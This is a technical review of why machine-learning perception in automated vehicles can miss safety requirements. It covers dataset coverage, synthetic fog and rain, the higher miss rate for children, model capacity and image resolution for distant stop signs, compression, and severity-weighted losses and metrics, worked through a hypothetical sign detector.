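| pair of levels | 1,086 | 172 |
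| triple of levels | 8,716 | 688 |
| full combination | 74,304 | 74,304 |

One image covers 21 pairs at once, so four well-chosen images of each sign could achieve pairwise coverage. But the case that Hawkins's experts consider hard, a partly hidden sign in fog and low light, combines three conditions, so pairwise coverage would not guarantee the team even one image of it.

Coverage also doesn't measure how varied the images in a cell are. The BSI list has a level for signs that are 50% obscured, but an image counts towards that level whether a branch hides the top of the sign or the letters. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, found that the location of the obstruction matters when detecting pedestrians. In their tests of eight detectors, including three versions of the recent YOLOv12, hidden joints in the lower body reduced detection more than a hidden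 head or upper body.

The evidence that coverage improves models is mixed. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites an earlier finding that datasets with greater coverage lead to better models. However, *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) notes that other researchers have criticised applying coverage to deep learning. Continuous quantities such as fog density have no natural levels, so measured coverage depends on where engineers draw the boundaries.

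A dataset that covers rare combinations of conditions evenly does not represent ordinary traffic, in which most frames are clear. In aviation, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) proposes two checks, following objectives of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Engineers first check whether the data reflect the distribution of conditions in the operational design domain (ODD), and add data if they do not. They check whether the combinations are complete only after this step, because any added data would change the result.

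Image counts can also exaggerate the amount of independent evidence. GTSRB has 30 images of each physical sign, all from one drive past it, so its 51,840 images show only 1,728 signs. (The number of weather combinations is also 1,728, by coincidence.) Rain, fog and damage hardly change during one pass. These three features and the 43 classes alone make 2,064 combinations, so 1,728 passes could not cover them all, whatever the weather. Rare conditions can also be missing. If one sign in 1,000 has a certain kind of damage, a random sample of 1,728 signs has an 18% chance of containing none.

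### German images for British roads

Hawkins's team meets data requirement 2, which permits only UK signs, by removing images of German signs that have no British use. This prevents the detector from learning irrelevant signs, but it does not add the British signs that are missing. Data requirement 4 is for an equal number of samples of every sign in the British regulations, which a German collection cannot supply. The team also merges several rare wildlife warnings into one class to balance the data, but this gives the detector no more examples of any particular animal.

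International agreement on signs helps only partly. The Vienna Convention specifies more than 300 categories of traffic sign, but *Cross-domain Few-shot In-context Learning for Enhancing Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) notes that the signs still differ visually between countries. Britain and Germany both use a red octagon with the word STOP for their stop signs, but the British "give way" sign has words on it and the German one does not.

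The surroundings differ too. German drivers keep to the right, so most signs in German road scenes stand on the right of the image, and a detector may learn this position as a shortcut. Mirroring the images would move these signs to the left, but it would also reverse letters and arrows. Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) left mirrored images out of their training in *Synset Signset Germany* for this reason.

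A better test of transfer leaves out a whole region. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* removed all images of a target region from every training source before testing a model there. The equivalent for the BSI detector would be to train it without any British images and then test it on British roads. If the detector did badly, the team would know that it needed British data.

### Synthetic rain, fog and signs

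Hawkins's team checks the distribution of conditions and finds too few images with heavy rain. It adds synthetic images, using generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog, and inspects a random sample of them.

Hawkins does not give the fog model, but a common one mixes the clear image with the colour of the fog:

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

Developers can add fog to a clear photograph with the formula I = Jt + A(1 − t), where t = e^(−βd). I is the brightness of a pixel in the foggy image, J is its brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. The value t is the share of contrast that remains. With β = 0.03 per metre, a sign at 20 metres keeps 55% of its contrast and a sign at 80 metres only 9%. Ordinary photographs do not record distance, and if developers use the same t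 for the whole image, a near sign fades as much as a distant one. Other effects, such as droplets on the lens or the glow of headlights, need separate models. Recordings on real roads also contain effects that the developers of a simulation did not think to include.

Synthetic images can also introduce new shortcuts. If all images of heavy rain come from one generator, a model may learn to handle that generator's rain but fail in real rain. Sielemann and colleagues mention that networks can adapt to the edges left when a program pastes a sign into a background.

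One synthetic dataset is a good test of how well synthetic images of traffic signs can replace real ones. It has 500 images for each of 211 German signs, including some introduced in 2020 that are still rare on the road. Its developers simulated lighting, shadows, dirt and camera errors, and trained the same type of network on different datasets. When tested on real images from the GTSRB dataset, the network trained on real images was 99.9% accurate. The one trained only on the new synthetic images was 98.3% accurate, which means it made more than ten times as many errors. A network trained on CATERED, an older synthetic dataset, reached only 76.4%, so the quality of the simulation matters a great deal.

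This result makes synthetic data a plausible remedy for a missing class, at least for cropped daytime images. The simulation omits retroreflection, the property that makes a sign shine in headlights, so it is less suitable for night scenes. Sielemann and colleagues also warn that synthetic images used for testing must meet much higher standards.

Other studies added synthetic data to real recordings. *SynthDrive* (2025) added 20% synthetic data to nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The average score across all classes rose by 2.1%, and the score for motorcycles rose by 4.0%. On a second dataset, adding tens of thousands of synthetic A-frame signs and warning tripods improved average precision for such rare objects by 3.5%. *RareBoost3D* (2025) reports improvements of 3 to 10% for people, bicycles and motorcycles in lidar data, compared with simple methods such as adding noise, but two other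 advanced methods did better for bicycles and motorcycles. *4D-RaDiff*, which generates radar data, helped most with pedestrians and bicycles, the rare classes in TruckScenes.

Synthetic data thus work better as a supplement than as a replacement. According to *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025), earlier lidar detectors trained only on synthetic data performed far worse than those trained on real data. The gains in the other studies are modest. A 4% increase for motorcycles narrows the gap in reliability between detecting motorcycles and detecting cars, but does not necessarily close it.

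### Children, adults and darkness

Li and colleagues measured how often eight pedestrian detectors missed people of different groups. They labelled 20,115 pedestrians by age and 16,070 by gender in 8,311 street images, and left out people who were mostly hidden or less than 50 pixels tall. The table shows the average share of pedestrians that the detectors missed.

| Group | All images | Day | Night |
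|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.75% | 18.80% | 37.72% |
| Children | 43.89% | 41.25% | 63.20% |
| Men | 20.32% | 17.24% | 33.20% |
| Women | 21.52% | 17.32% | 36.57% |

The detectors missed children far more often than adults. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 pairings of a detector with a dataset, although only 591 of the labelled pedestrians were children. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already found that older detectors performed clearly worse on children. Errors can also depend on a combination of conditions, such as gender and lighting. By day the detectors missed men and women at almost the same rate, but at night they missed women more often, and the difference was statistically significant for six of the eight detectors.

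It is less clear that missing training data caused the gap between children and adults. Children made up about 3% of the people labelled by age, so they are probably rare in similar training data too. But Li and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because children occupy fewer pixels and small objects are hard to detect. More images of children should help if they are rare in the training data, but if they cover too few pixels, the vehicle needs a sharper camera or a lower speed. Comparing children with adults who appear the same size in the image would help to separate the two causes.

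Miss rates also varied by detector. Faster R-CNN, a general object detector, missed 26% of the children, while PRNet, which specialises in pedestrians, missed 61% of the children and 45% of the adults. Even so, all eight detectors did worse on children than on adults.

### Large pretrained models

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from captioned pictures on the web, often hundreds of millions or more. No vehicle manufacturer could record such a variety of scenes, so a model trained this way may have fewer gaps.

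In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 vision-language models without further training. On ImageNet, a general test of recognition, larger models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.68 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation between size and accuracy in the worst-performing group was 0.48 on a test with one misleading attribute and only 0.05 on UrbanCars, which has two. The amount of training data still correlated with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, at 0.41.

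Two of the models scored about 83% on ImageNet, but in their worst UrbanCars groups one scored 86.4% and the other 31.2%. Guessing between two types of car would give 50%, so the surroundings must have misled the second model. A developer who chose between them by ImageNet accuracy would not have noticed this difference.

The choice of data made a large difference. Models trained on a filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% in the worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to curation alone, but that claim is too strong because the two averages cover different sets of models. Comparisons that changed only the dataset still tended to favour larger and curated collections.

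*From What to How* (2025) reports more favourable results for larger models. Larger versions of CLIP were consistently better at distinguishing members of a class from misleading images. This partly agrees with the correlation of 0.48 for a single misleading attribute. But when Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger one did worse on that test in 16 of 26 cases. Larger models are often trained on more data too, which may explain much of their advantage.

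Broad pretraining data can also lack combinations of concepts. Uselis and colleagues found that LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, contains few or no examples of many plausible pairs, such as "tiny seat". They tested two families of pretrained models, CLIP and DINO, on unseen combinations. Both did better than a network trained from scratch, but they still improved when the researchers showed them more varied combinations. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that CLIP's accuracy on a pair of concepts depends strongly on how often the two appeared together in its training data. Some of the test images in this study came from image generators, which may draw unusual pairs badly, so the effect may be smaller than it appears.

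Pretraining therefore reduces these gaps but does not remove them, and it makes them harder to find. The BSI detector's five data requirements apply to the images the team collects for the new vehicle, but not to the data used to train the parameters that the detector reuses from an autonomous truck.

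## Models too simple for the task

Adding images closes a gap in the data only if the model can represent the pattern in them. The network may have too few parameters to do so, or it may receive the images at too low a resolution to show the pattern. Engineers often set these limits early in a project to suit the computer in the vehicle, before anybody knows how hard the task is.

### Three sources of error

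Even the best possible function makes mistakes, because some images, such as one of a sign whitened by low sun, do not contain the answer. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, therefore measure how much worse a trained model is than that best function, and divide the excess into three parts:

E = E(approximation) + E(estimation) + E(optimisation)

Approximation error is the gap between the best possible function and the best one the chosen architecture can express. Estimation error arises because developers fit the model to a limited sample instead of all the data it will receive in use. Optimisation error arises if they stop training before reaching the lowest loss on that sample.

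A tiny task shows the difference. Two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, are each dark (0) or bright (1), and the model has to report whether there is an edge between them. The right answer is "edge" for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and "no edge" for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose that the model reports an edge whenever

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

On a graph with x₁ and x₂ as its axes, this rule separates the two answers with a straight line. To get both edges right, w₁ + b and w₂ + b must be positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be positive. To get the other two pairs right, b and w₁ + w₂ + b must be zero or less. These also add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, which would then have to be zero or less, so no values of w₁, w₂ and b get all four pairs right.

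The model's error here is all approximation error. The best line classifies three of the four pairs correctly, so if all four are equally common, the model is wrong at least 25% of the time, whether it has a hundred training examples or a million. Training with the logarithmic loss does not produce that line, because the lowest average loss (about 0.69) comes from giving every pair a probability of 0.5.

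A slightly larger model removes this error. If one unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another max(0, x₂ − x₁), their sum is 1 at an edge and 0 elsewhere. This model can still have estimation error if the training set lacks the pair (1, 1), because it may fit the other three pairs perfectly and still predict an edge at (1, 1). A few more examples would correct this. It can also have optimisation error if the developers stop fitting too early, because the outputs may still depend mainly on the random starting values.

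In the classical account, a more flexible architecture lowers approximation error but raises estimation error, because it overfits more easily. Bottou and Bousquet add computing time to this trade-off. When time is short, fitting less exactly and using more examples can be better.

Abrecht and colleagues describe neural networks as universal function approximators, but this does not rule out approximation error. In *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that the classical theorems behind this description do not state how large a network has to be, and they report a later result that does. For a function of d inputs with smoothness s, a network with n parameters can achieve an error roughly proportional to n^(−s/d). With s = 1 and ten inputs, halving this guaranteed error takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many parameters. Networks can handle photographs with thousands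 of pixels, so photographs must be far more regular than this worst case. Still, the theory does not guarantee that a network of a given size is large enough for traffic signs.

### When the limit belongs to the specification

Many functions share the computer in a self-driving vehicle. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, point out that this restricts which networks developers can choose and how many redundant ones they can run. A slow network is also dangerous. Karjol and Hanna (2026), in *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, note that a car at 60 miles an hour travels more than five metres during a delay of 200 milliseconds.

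Any undersized model could be classed as a performance insufficiency, since ISO lists limited computing performance as an example of one. The limit on the model's size is often also a written requirement. Suppose the system architect allows the stop-sign detector ten million parameters because the detector in an earlier vehicle had that many. If no detector of that size can reach the required mean average precision of 0.90 in fog, the requirements contradict each other, and the size limit is an insufficiency of specification.

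Abrecht and colleagues treat the choice of architecture as a design decision that developers must justify with evidence about its possible negative effects. One way to get such evidence is to train a much larger model on the same images, even if it is too large to run in the vehicle. If the larger model detects signs that the small one misses, the developers know how much accuracy they lose by limiting the model's size.

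### A sign nine pixels wide

The resolution of the images is easier to check. The BSI detector has to recognise stop signs up to 80 metres away. Assume that a sign is 0.75 metres wide and faces the camera, that the image is sharp, and that the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. (The focal length is the distance from lens to sensor, expressed here in pixel widths.) The width of the sign in the image is then

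1,000 × 0.75 / 80 ≈ 9.4 pixels

If the camera's images are 1,280 pixels wide and the detector accepts 640 by 640 pixels, the input size that Karjol and Hanna used, shrinking the images to fit reduces computation but halves the width of every sign.

| Distance | Sign in the full image | Sign in the halved image |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 9.4 pixels | 4.7 pixels |
| 60 m | 12.5 pixels | 6.3 pixels |
| 40 m | 18.8 pixels | 9.4 pixels |
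| 20 m | 37.5 pixels | 18.8 pixels |

At 80 metres, the four letters of STOP have at most about two pixels each in the full image and one in the halved image. The outline does not help much either, because the corners of an octagon reach beyond a circle of the same width by only 0.4 pixels, or 0.2 after halving. A British no-entry sign, a red disc with a white bar, would look much like a stop sign.

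Detectors miss small objects more often than large ones. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) reports that a detector of people in aerial images found 80% of those between 32 and 72 pixels tall, 73% of those between 20 and 32, and 59% of those between 12 and 20. These rates may not apply to signs. But even if the sign detector found every sign at least 12 pixels wide, it would also have to find most of the smaller ones to reach the required 95% overall. At a steady speed, the sign is less than 12 pixels wide in 22% of the frames taken within 80 metres, and the detector would have to find it in 77% of those frames. With halved images, the sign is less than 12 pixels wide in 61% of the frames, and the detector would have to find it in 92% of them.

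More training images or more parameters can't restore the lost detail. The distance of 80 metres follows from the vehicle's speed and braking, and the 640 pixels from the computing budget. Each figure may be reasonable, but if nobody has compared them, the specification may require something impossible. The team could use full resolution for the part of the image where signs usually appear, fit a lens with a narrower view, or lower the vehicle's maximum speed so that a shorter distance is enough.

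### What shrinking a model costs

Developers can also train a large model and compress it afterwards. Pruning sets some of the parameters to zero. Quantisation stores numbers less precisely, typically with 8 bits instead of 32. Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a large one, the teacher.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) showed in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that average accuracy hides much of the harm done by compressing a network. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Removing 90% of the parameters lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but the accuracy of 637 classes changed significantly relative to the average, and the losses were larger than the gains. Pruned networks were also more sensitive to blur, noise and fog. One form of 8-bit quantisation affected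 only 119 classes. Some of those must be due to chance, since a 5% significance threshold would flag about 50 classes even if nothing had changed.

Lost capacity explained only part of the damage from pruning. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine images on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed. About 20% of these images had a wrong or inadequate label, and 44% required a fine distinction between similar classes, compared with 9% of other images in each case.

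ImageNet's classes are balanced, so tests on it cannot show how pruning affects rare classes. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, used medical images instead. In their set of chest X-rays, the most common class had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. With all four pruning methods they compared, accuracy generally fell earlier and further for the rarer diseases. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, attribute such differences partly to how close a group's examples lie to the boundary between two answers, where a small change in the model can change the answer.

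Evidence from driving is less clear. Karjol and Hanna trained a large detector and two small ones, one of them by distillation, on 70,000 road images containing about 91,000 pedestrians but only 3,000 motorcycles. The table gives mean average precision.

| Detector | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Motorcyclists | All classes | All classes, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (43.7 million parameters) | 0.685 | 0.522 | 0.503 | 0.595 | 0.456 |
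| Small (11.2 million) | 0.613 | 0.453 | 0.440 | 0.533 | 0.502 |
| Small, distilled | 0.613 | 0.450 | 0.440 | 0.532 | 0.502 |

Karjol and Hanna conclude that the small detectors lack the capacity for rare classes. Their figures support this only weakly, because scores fell by more points for pedestrians than for motorcyclists, who are rarer. The drop was about 11% of the large detector's score for pedestrians and 13% for the two rarer groups. Distillation increased the share of detections that were correct from 63% to 72%, but hardly increased the share of objects found.

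Quantisation reversed the ranking, so a team that chose the large detector for its original score would end up with the worst of the three in the vehicle. The conversion procedure may be part of the cause. *Moving Like a Human* reports that a software library's default quantisation settings nearly halved a detector's accuracy, while better settings preserved almost all of it.

In *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), quantisation made a detector return no detections. Its last layer used one scale for both box coordinates, which ran from 0 to 640, and confidences, which ran from 0 to 1. The smallest step on this scale was 7.71, so a confidence of 0.85 was rounded to zero. The developers fixed this by leaving the last layer unquantised. Any test would reveal this total failure, but a partial one is easier to overlook. The ship detector in *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth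 Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026) became less confident after quantisation and found about 8 percentage points fewer vessels. Lowering the confidence threshold recovered most of them but also produced more false alarms.

*Wake Vision* (2024) reports that 8-bit quantisation changed a person-detection model's scores by no more than 0.004, even on unusual images, and suggests that the task may be too simple to show quantisation's effect. Results from *On-chip Hyperspectral Image Segmentation with Fully Convolutional Networks for Scene Understanding* (2024) fit this explanation. When the researchers divided driving scenes into three classes, 8-bit models performed as well as models with higher numerical precision, but with five classes they performed worse. An easy task probably leaves a network with spare capacity.

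Distillation can redistribute errors too. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, found that it significantly changed accuracy for up to 41% of classes, although overall accuracy was maintained. Raising the "temperature", which makes the teacher's probabilities less extreme, could reduce the differences between student and teacher. In one pair of ImageNet models, the number of classes that differed fell from 397 to 206. For the BSI detector, developers would therefore have to check the score of 0.90 on the compressed model separately for each range of fog, obscuration and damage.

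### When a larger model does worse

A larger model, the obvious remedy for an undersized one, can make more errors in small groups if the data contain a shortcut. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. In one experiment, networks classified hair in photographs of celebrities as blonde or not. Few of the blonde people were men, so gender was a misleading clue. The researchers gave each group the same total weight in the loss, which made every blonde man count for more. As they widened the network, average error fell, but error in the worst group rose from 25.6% to over 60%.

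Sagawa and colleagues' explanation is that a large network can memorise exceptions. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 stop signs in the training data stand in front of hedges. A small network cannot memorise the other 50, so if they carry enough weight in training, it has to learn what the signs look like. A large network can rely on the hedges and memorise the 50 exceptions, which does not help it recognise new signs without hedges. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the solution that requires the least memorising. In their simulations, larger models did worse on minority groups only when those groups were small enough and the misleading clue was informative enough.

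As a remedy, they also tried discarding images from the larger groups until all groups were the same size, which left only 3.4% of the celebrity photographs. A large network trained on those photographs had an error of 15.1% in the worst group, and its average error was slightly lower than that of the best small network trained on the full set.

*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) examined ordinary training, which gives small groups no extra weight. Across several architectures and datasets, larger models did no worse on the worst group, and larger pretrained models often did better. This is consistent with the earlier result, because Sagawa and colleagues had found that, without reweighting, models of every size do badly on the worst group. *AGRO* (2022) reports that larger models improved both average and worst-group accuracy but did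 not narrow the gap between them. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) still describes the relationship between model size and robustness as "incompletely understood".

The effect of model size depends on the weighting, the balance of the data and the pretraining. If a team gives extra weight to half-hidden signs in fog and then switches to a larger network, it has to measure the error on those signs again, because that error can grow while the average error falls.

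## Loss functions and metrics that misstate the requirement

A team that gives half-hidden signs extra weight changes the loss function, which otherwise treats a missed stop sign like any other mistake. The loss determines which parameter changes count as improvements, while the metric determines which trained model the team chooses and whether that model is good enough. Either can fail to match the safety requirement even if every image and label is correct.

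### Frequent errors and dangerous errors

Researchers call the usual procedure, minimising the average loss over the n training examples, empirical risk minimisation. The effect of averaging is easier to see if one sorts the examples into kinds of situation, such as stop signs in fog. If nₖ examples belong to kind k and their average loss is Lₖ, the overall average is

L(θ) = Σ (nₖ/n) · Lₖ(θ)

Each kind of situation counts in the loss in proportion to its frequency. In safety engineering, risk is typically exposure (how often a situation occurs) times severity (how much harm an error in it would do). Abrecht and colleagues point out that a representative dataset captures exposure, but developers have to add severity to the loss themselves. Cross-entropy, the usual negative-logarithm loss, does not include severity.

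Suppose a batch contains 990 images of other signs and ten of stop signs. The model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on each of the 990 and only 0.1 on each stop sign. The 990 images add 990 × 0.105 = 104.3 to the total loss, and the ten stop signs add 10 × 2.303 = 23.0. Raising the probability on the 990 from 0.9 to 0.95 would lower the total by 53.5, although the model already labels them correctly. Raising the probability on all ten stop signs from 0.1 to 1 would lower it by only 23.0.

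### Three corrections

Developers can multiply the loss on each example by a weight for its class. They often make this weight inversely proportional to the class's number of examples, which here gives each stop sign 99 times the weight of another image. Such weights correct only for rarity, so a wildlife warning with half as many images as the stop sign would get twice the stop sign's weight, although missing it is less likely to cause a crash. Weights that reflect severity have to come from an analysis of accidents. Developers can achieve a similar effect by repeating dangerous examples in the training data, which Abrecht and colleagues call an "adjusted exposure".

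Focal loss, which is common in object detectors, instead reduces the loss on examples that the model already handles well. If p is the probability of the correct label, the loss is

ℓ = −α · (1 − p)^γ · ln p

where α is a constant, set to 1 here. With an exponent γ of 2, an example predicted correctly at 0.9 has its loss multiplied by 0.1² = 0.01, while one at 0.1 has it multiplied by 0.81.

| Loss | 990 other signs at 0.9 | 10 stop signs at 0.1 | Stop signs' share of the total |
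|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 104.3 | 23.0 | 18% |
| Class weight of 99 for stop signs | 104.3 | 2,279.6 | 96% |
| Focal loss, exponent 2 | 1.0 | 18.7 | 95% |

The last two rows look alike only because the stop signs in this batch are both rare and difficult. Focal loss weights images by difficulty, so a faint sign on a side street counts as much as an equally faint one on the vehicle's path. It also gives mislabelled images more weight, because a good model assigns a low probability to a wrong label.

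The third correction leaves training alone and changes how the vehicle uses the output. Suppose that the model gives a stop sign a probability of p, and that a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. Ignoring the sign has an expected cost of 99p, and stopping for it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Stopping is cheaper if

99p > 1 − p, or p > 0.01

A vehicle that stopped only when the probability exceeded 0.5 would ignore many signs for which it should stop. But a lower threshold works only if the probabilities are accurate, and Abrecht and colleagues note that neural networks' probabilities are usually poorly calibrated, especially on unfamiliar data. If the model outputs 0.005 in thick fog when the true probability is 0.05, the vehicle will not stop when it should.

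Weighting the loss and lowering the decision threshold can each account for the greater harm of missing a stop sign, but combining them can count that harm twice. A model trained with a weight of 99 on stop signs outputs about 0.5 when the true probability is 0.01. If another engineer then sets the threshold at 0.01, the vehicle will brake whenever the true probability exceeds about one in 10,000, and may be hit from behind.

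### The sign that the detector never sees

Average metrics have the same weakness as average losses. In a test with 100 frames of each of the 20 signs, the earlier detector, which always detects 19 of the signs and never detects the twentieth, succeeds in 1,900 of 2,000 frames, or 95%. A detector that misses five scattered frames of every sign gets the same score.

The first detector has a one in 20 chance of missing a sign altogether. If the second detector's misses were independent, with a probability of 5% in each frame, its chance of missing a sign in ten successive frames would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

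Counting frames also gives the least weight to the fastest approaches, even though faster vehicles need more distance to stop. At 60 miles an hour a vehicle covers the last 80 metres in half the time it takes at 30, so the camera records half as many frames of the sign.

A better test would count approaches, and treat a sign as detected only if the decision component receives enough detections while the vehicle can still brake. This test would need many more signs, because the 2,000 frames show only 20. Even if a detector finds all 20, the true miss rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 signs without a miss.

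### What a score of 0.90 leaves open

A mean average precision of 0.90 does not by itself establish that the BSI detector meets its limits on missed frames, false detections and position. To calculate average precision for stop signs, engineers sort the detections by confidence and work down the list. At each point they record recall (the share of real signs found so far) and precision (the share of detections so far that are correct). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

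A detector that finds 90% of the signs and makes no false detections scores 0.90. It misses signs in 10% of frames, twice the rate the first safety requirement allows.

Another detector could find every sign with a precision of 0.9 at every point in the ranked list, which also gives an average precision of 0.90. For 1,000 signs, it would make about 111 false detections. If each falls in a different frame without a sign, and the test set has 10,000 such frames, 1.1% of them have a false detection, just over the limit of 1% (on the likelier reading of that requirement). With 100,000 such frames, the rate would be 0.1%, well within the limit. The average precision is the same in both cases because its calculation doesn't include the number of frames without a sign.

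Average precision also summarises the detector's performance across all confidence thresholds, but the vehicle uses only one. A detector can therefore score well and still have poor recall at the threshold the team sets.

Position is harder still. Engineers count a detection as correct if its box has a high enough intersection over union (IoU) with the true box. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. To justify the score, Hawkins asks the team to show that a box that fails this test also violates the limit of 1.2 metres. The team instead needs to show the converse, that every box that violates the limit also fails the test, because otherwise a dangerous error can pass.

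The IoU test is too lenient about distance and too strict about sideways errors. With the camera and sign assumed earlier, a sign 80 metres away is 9.4 pixels wide. If the detected box is one pixel too wide and one pixel too high, the IoU is still 0.82, well above the common minimum of 0.5, but a vehicle that judged distance from the size of the box would place the sign at 72 metres, nearly eight metres too close. A box displaced sideways by ten pixels would not overlap the sign, so its IoU would be zero, even though it would be only 0.8 metres from the true position.

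To keep the error in distance below 1.2 metres, the IoU would have to be at least 0.88 for a sign 20 metres away and 0.97 for one 80 metres away. At 80 metres, this allows an error of about a seventh of a pixel in the width of the box. No single minimum IoU matches the requirement, and the vehicle would probably need a map, another sensor or measurements from several frames to meet it at 80 metres. Engineers can avoid the problem by testing the three safety requirements separately, in their own units, and using average precision only to compare candidate models.

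### Weighting pedestrians by danger

Few researchers have tested a loss that includes the danger to individual people. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, gave each pedestrian in the training data a criticality score κ between 0 and 1. Two thirds of the score depends on the earliest time the vehicle and the pedestrian could collide, given every movement the pedestrian could make, and one third depends on the distance between them. They changed the exponent of the focal loss from 2 to 2 − κ.

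For a pedestrian in the greatest danger, this change makes the loss ten times as large when the detector's confidence is 0.9, twice as large at 0.5, but only 11% larger at 0.1. It therefore increases the loss least for the people the detector misses most clearly. A simple severity weight would multiply all three losses by the same factor.

Lyssenko and colleagues trained two detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, and tested them on nuScenes. They called a pedestrian critical if a collision was possible within 1.7 seconds and the distance was under 20 metres.

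| Loss | RetinaNet: critical pedestrians found | RetinaNet: precision | FCOS: critical pedestrians found | FCOS: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal, exponent 2 | 88.1% | 78.2% | 91.8% | 31.6% |
| Focal, exponent 1 for everyone | 89.9% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 32.0% |
| Exponent lowered by criticality | 90.6% | 77.8% | 95.0% | 32.2% |
| Exponent lowered by distance alone | 90.6% | 72.1% | 95.0% | 29.1% |

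The criticality score raised recall by 2.5 percentage points for RetinaNet and 3.2 for FCOS. Only 159 pedestrians in the test were critical, so RetinaNet found about four more of them and FCOS about five more. Chance alone would typically shift a recall of 90%, measured on 159 people, by about 2.4 points. Testing every loss on the same people makes the comparison somewhat more reliable than that figure suggests, but the evidence is still weak. For RetinaNet, lowering the exponent for everyone produced most of the gain without any information about danger. The FCOS result supports the method better, because the same general change made that detector worse.

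The drawbacks appear small. Average precision fell by 0.001 for RetinaNet and 0.002 for FCOS. The effect on recall for pedestrians outside the danger zones is less clear, because Lyssenko and colleagues give two different figures for each retrained detector. For RetinaNet, one is slightly below the original 44.1% and the other is well above, at 49.2%. The researchers could not calculate precision separately for the critical zone, so the number of needless emergency stops is unknown. With FCOS, about two thirds of all pedestrian detections were false, whichever loss it used.

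With distance alone, the detectors found as many critical pedestrians as with the full score, but precision fell by 5.7 points for RetinaNet and 3.1 for FCOS. A team without a model of how pedestrians move could start with distance and accept more false detections.

Reporting results separately for critical and non-critical pedestrians is useful even without a new loss. Critical pedestrians made up 2.1% of the test set, so if RetinaNet had missed all of them, its overall recall would have fallen by less than two points. With the ordinary focal loss, it found 88.1% of them but only 44.1% of the non-critical pedestrians, many of whom were far away. Abrecht and colleagues warn that an average over all objects can underestimate safety for this reason. Such an average can also lead a team to choose the wrong exponent. RetinaNet's average precision was higher with an exponent of 2 than with an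 exponent of 1 (0.441 against 0.429), but it found more critical pedestrians with an exponent of 1.

Other researchers have built the time to a possible collision into their metrics. Lyssenko and colleagues object that several of these metrics assume constant speed and direction, an assumption that fails for a pedestrian stepping off a kerb.

### Whether weights survive training

A more fundamental objection is that weighting may have no lasting effect on a large network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, with weights that ranged from 256 to 1 in favour of one animal to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training data, there was no clear relation left. Networks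 with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, and networks that differed only in their random starting values agreed on 78%. (The first figure compares majority votes of nine networks, which probably raises it a little.)

This happens because a large network can label every training image correctly and then lower the loss further just by making its scores more extreme. Once every example's loss is close to zero, multiplying it by 99 changes little. Earlier theory had shown that in simple linear networks, the boundary between two classes settles as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, so its position depends on where those examples lie and not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extended the theory to explain Byrd and Lipton's observations. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting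 in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reached the same conclusion from a smaller set of experiments.

Re-weighting the loss changes what a network learns first. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) tests this on images of four handwritten digits, two with 100 training examples each and two with ten. With the ordinary loss, the network separated the two common digits by step 40 but did not separate the two rare ones until step 183. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, a class with R times as many examples is learned about √R times as fast. Suitable weights cancel this advantage but do not change the end result.

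The length of training therefore matters. Byrd and Lipton found that a language model needed more than 100 passes before its results settled, although developers usually stop after three or four. The pedestrian detectors trained with the safety-adapted loss also had only about four passes, so their results neither contradict the objection nor show that the gain would survive longer training.

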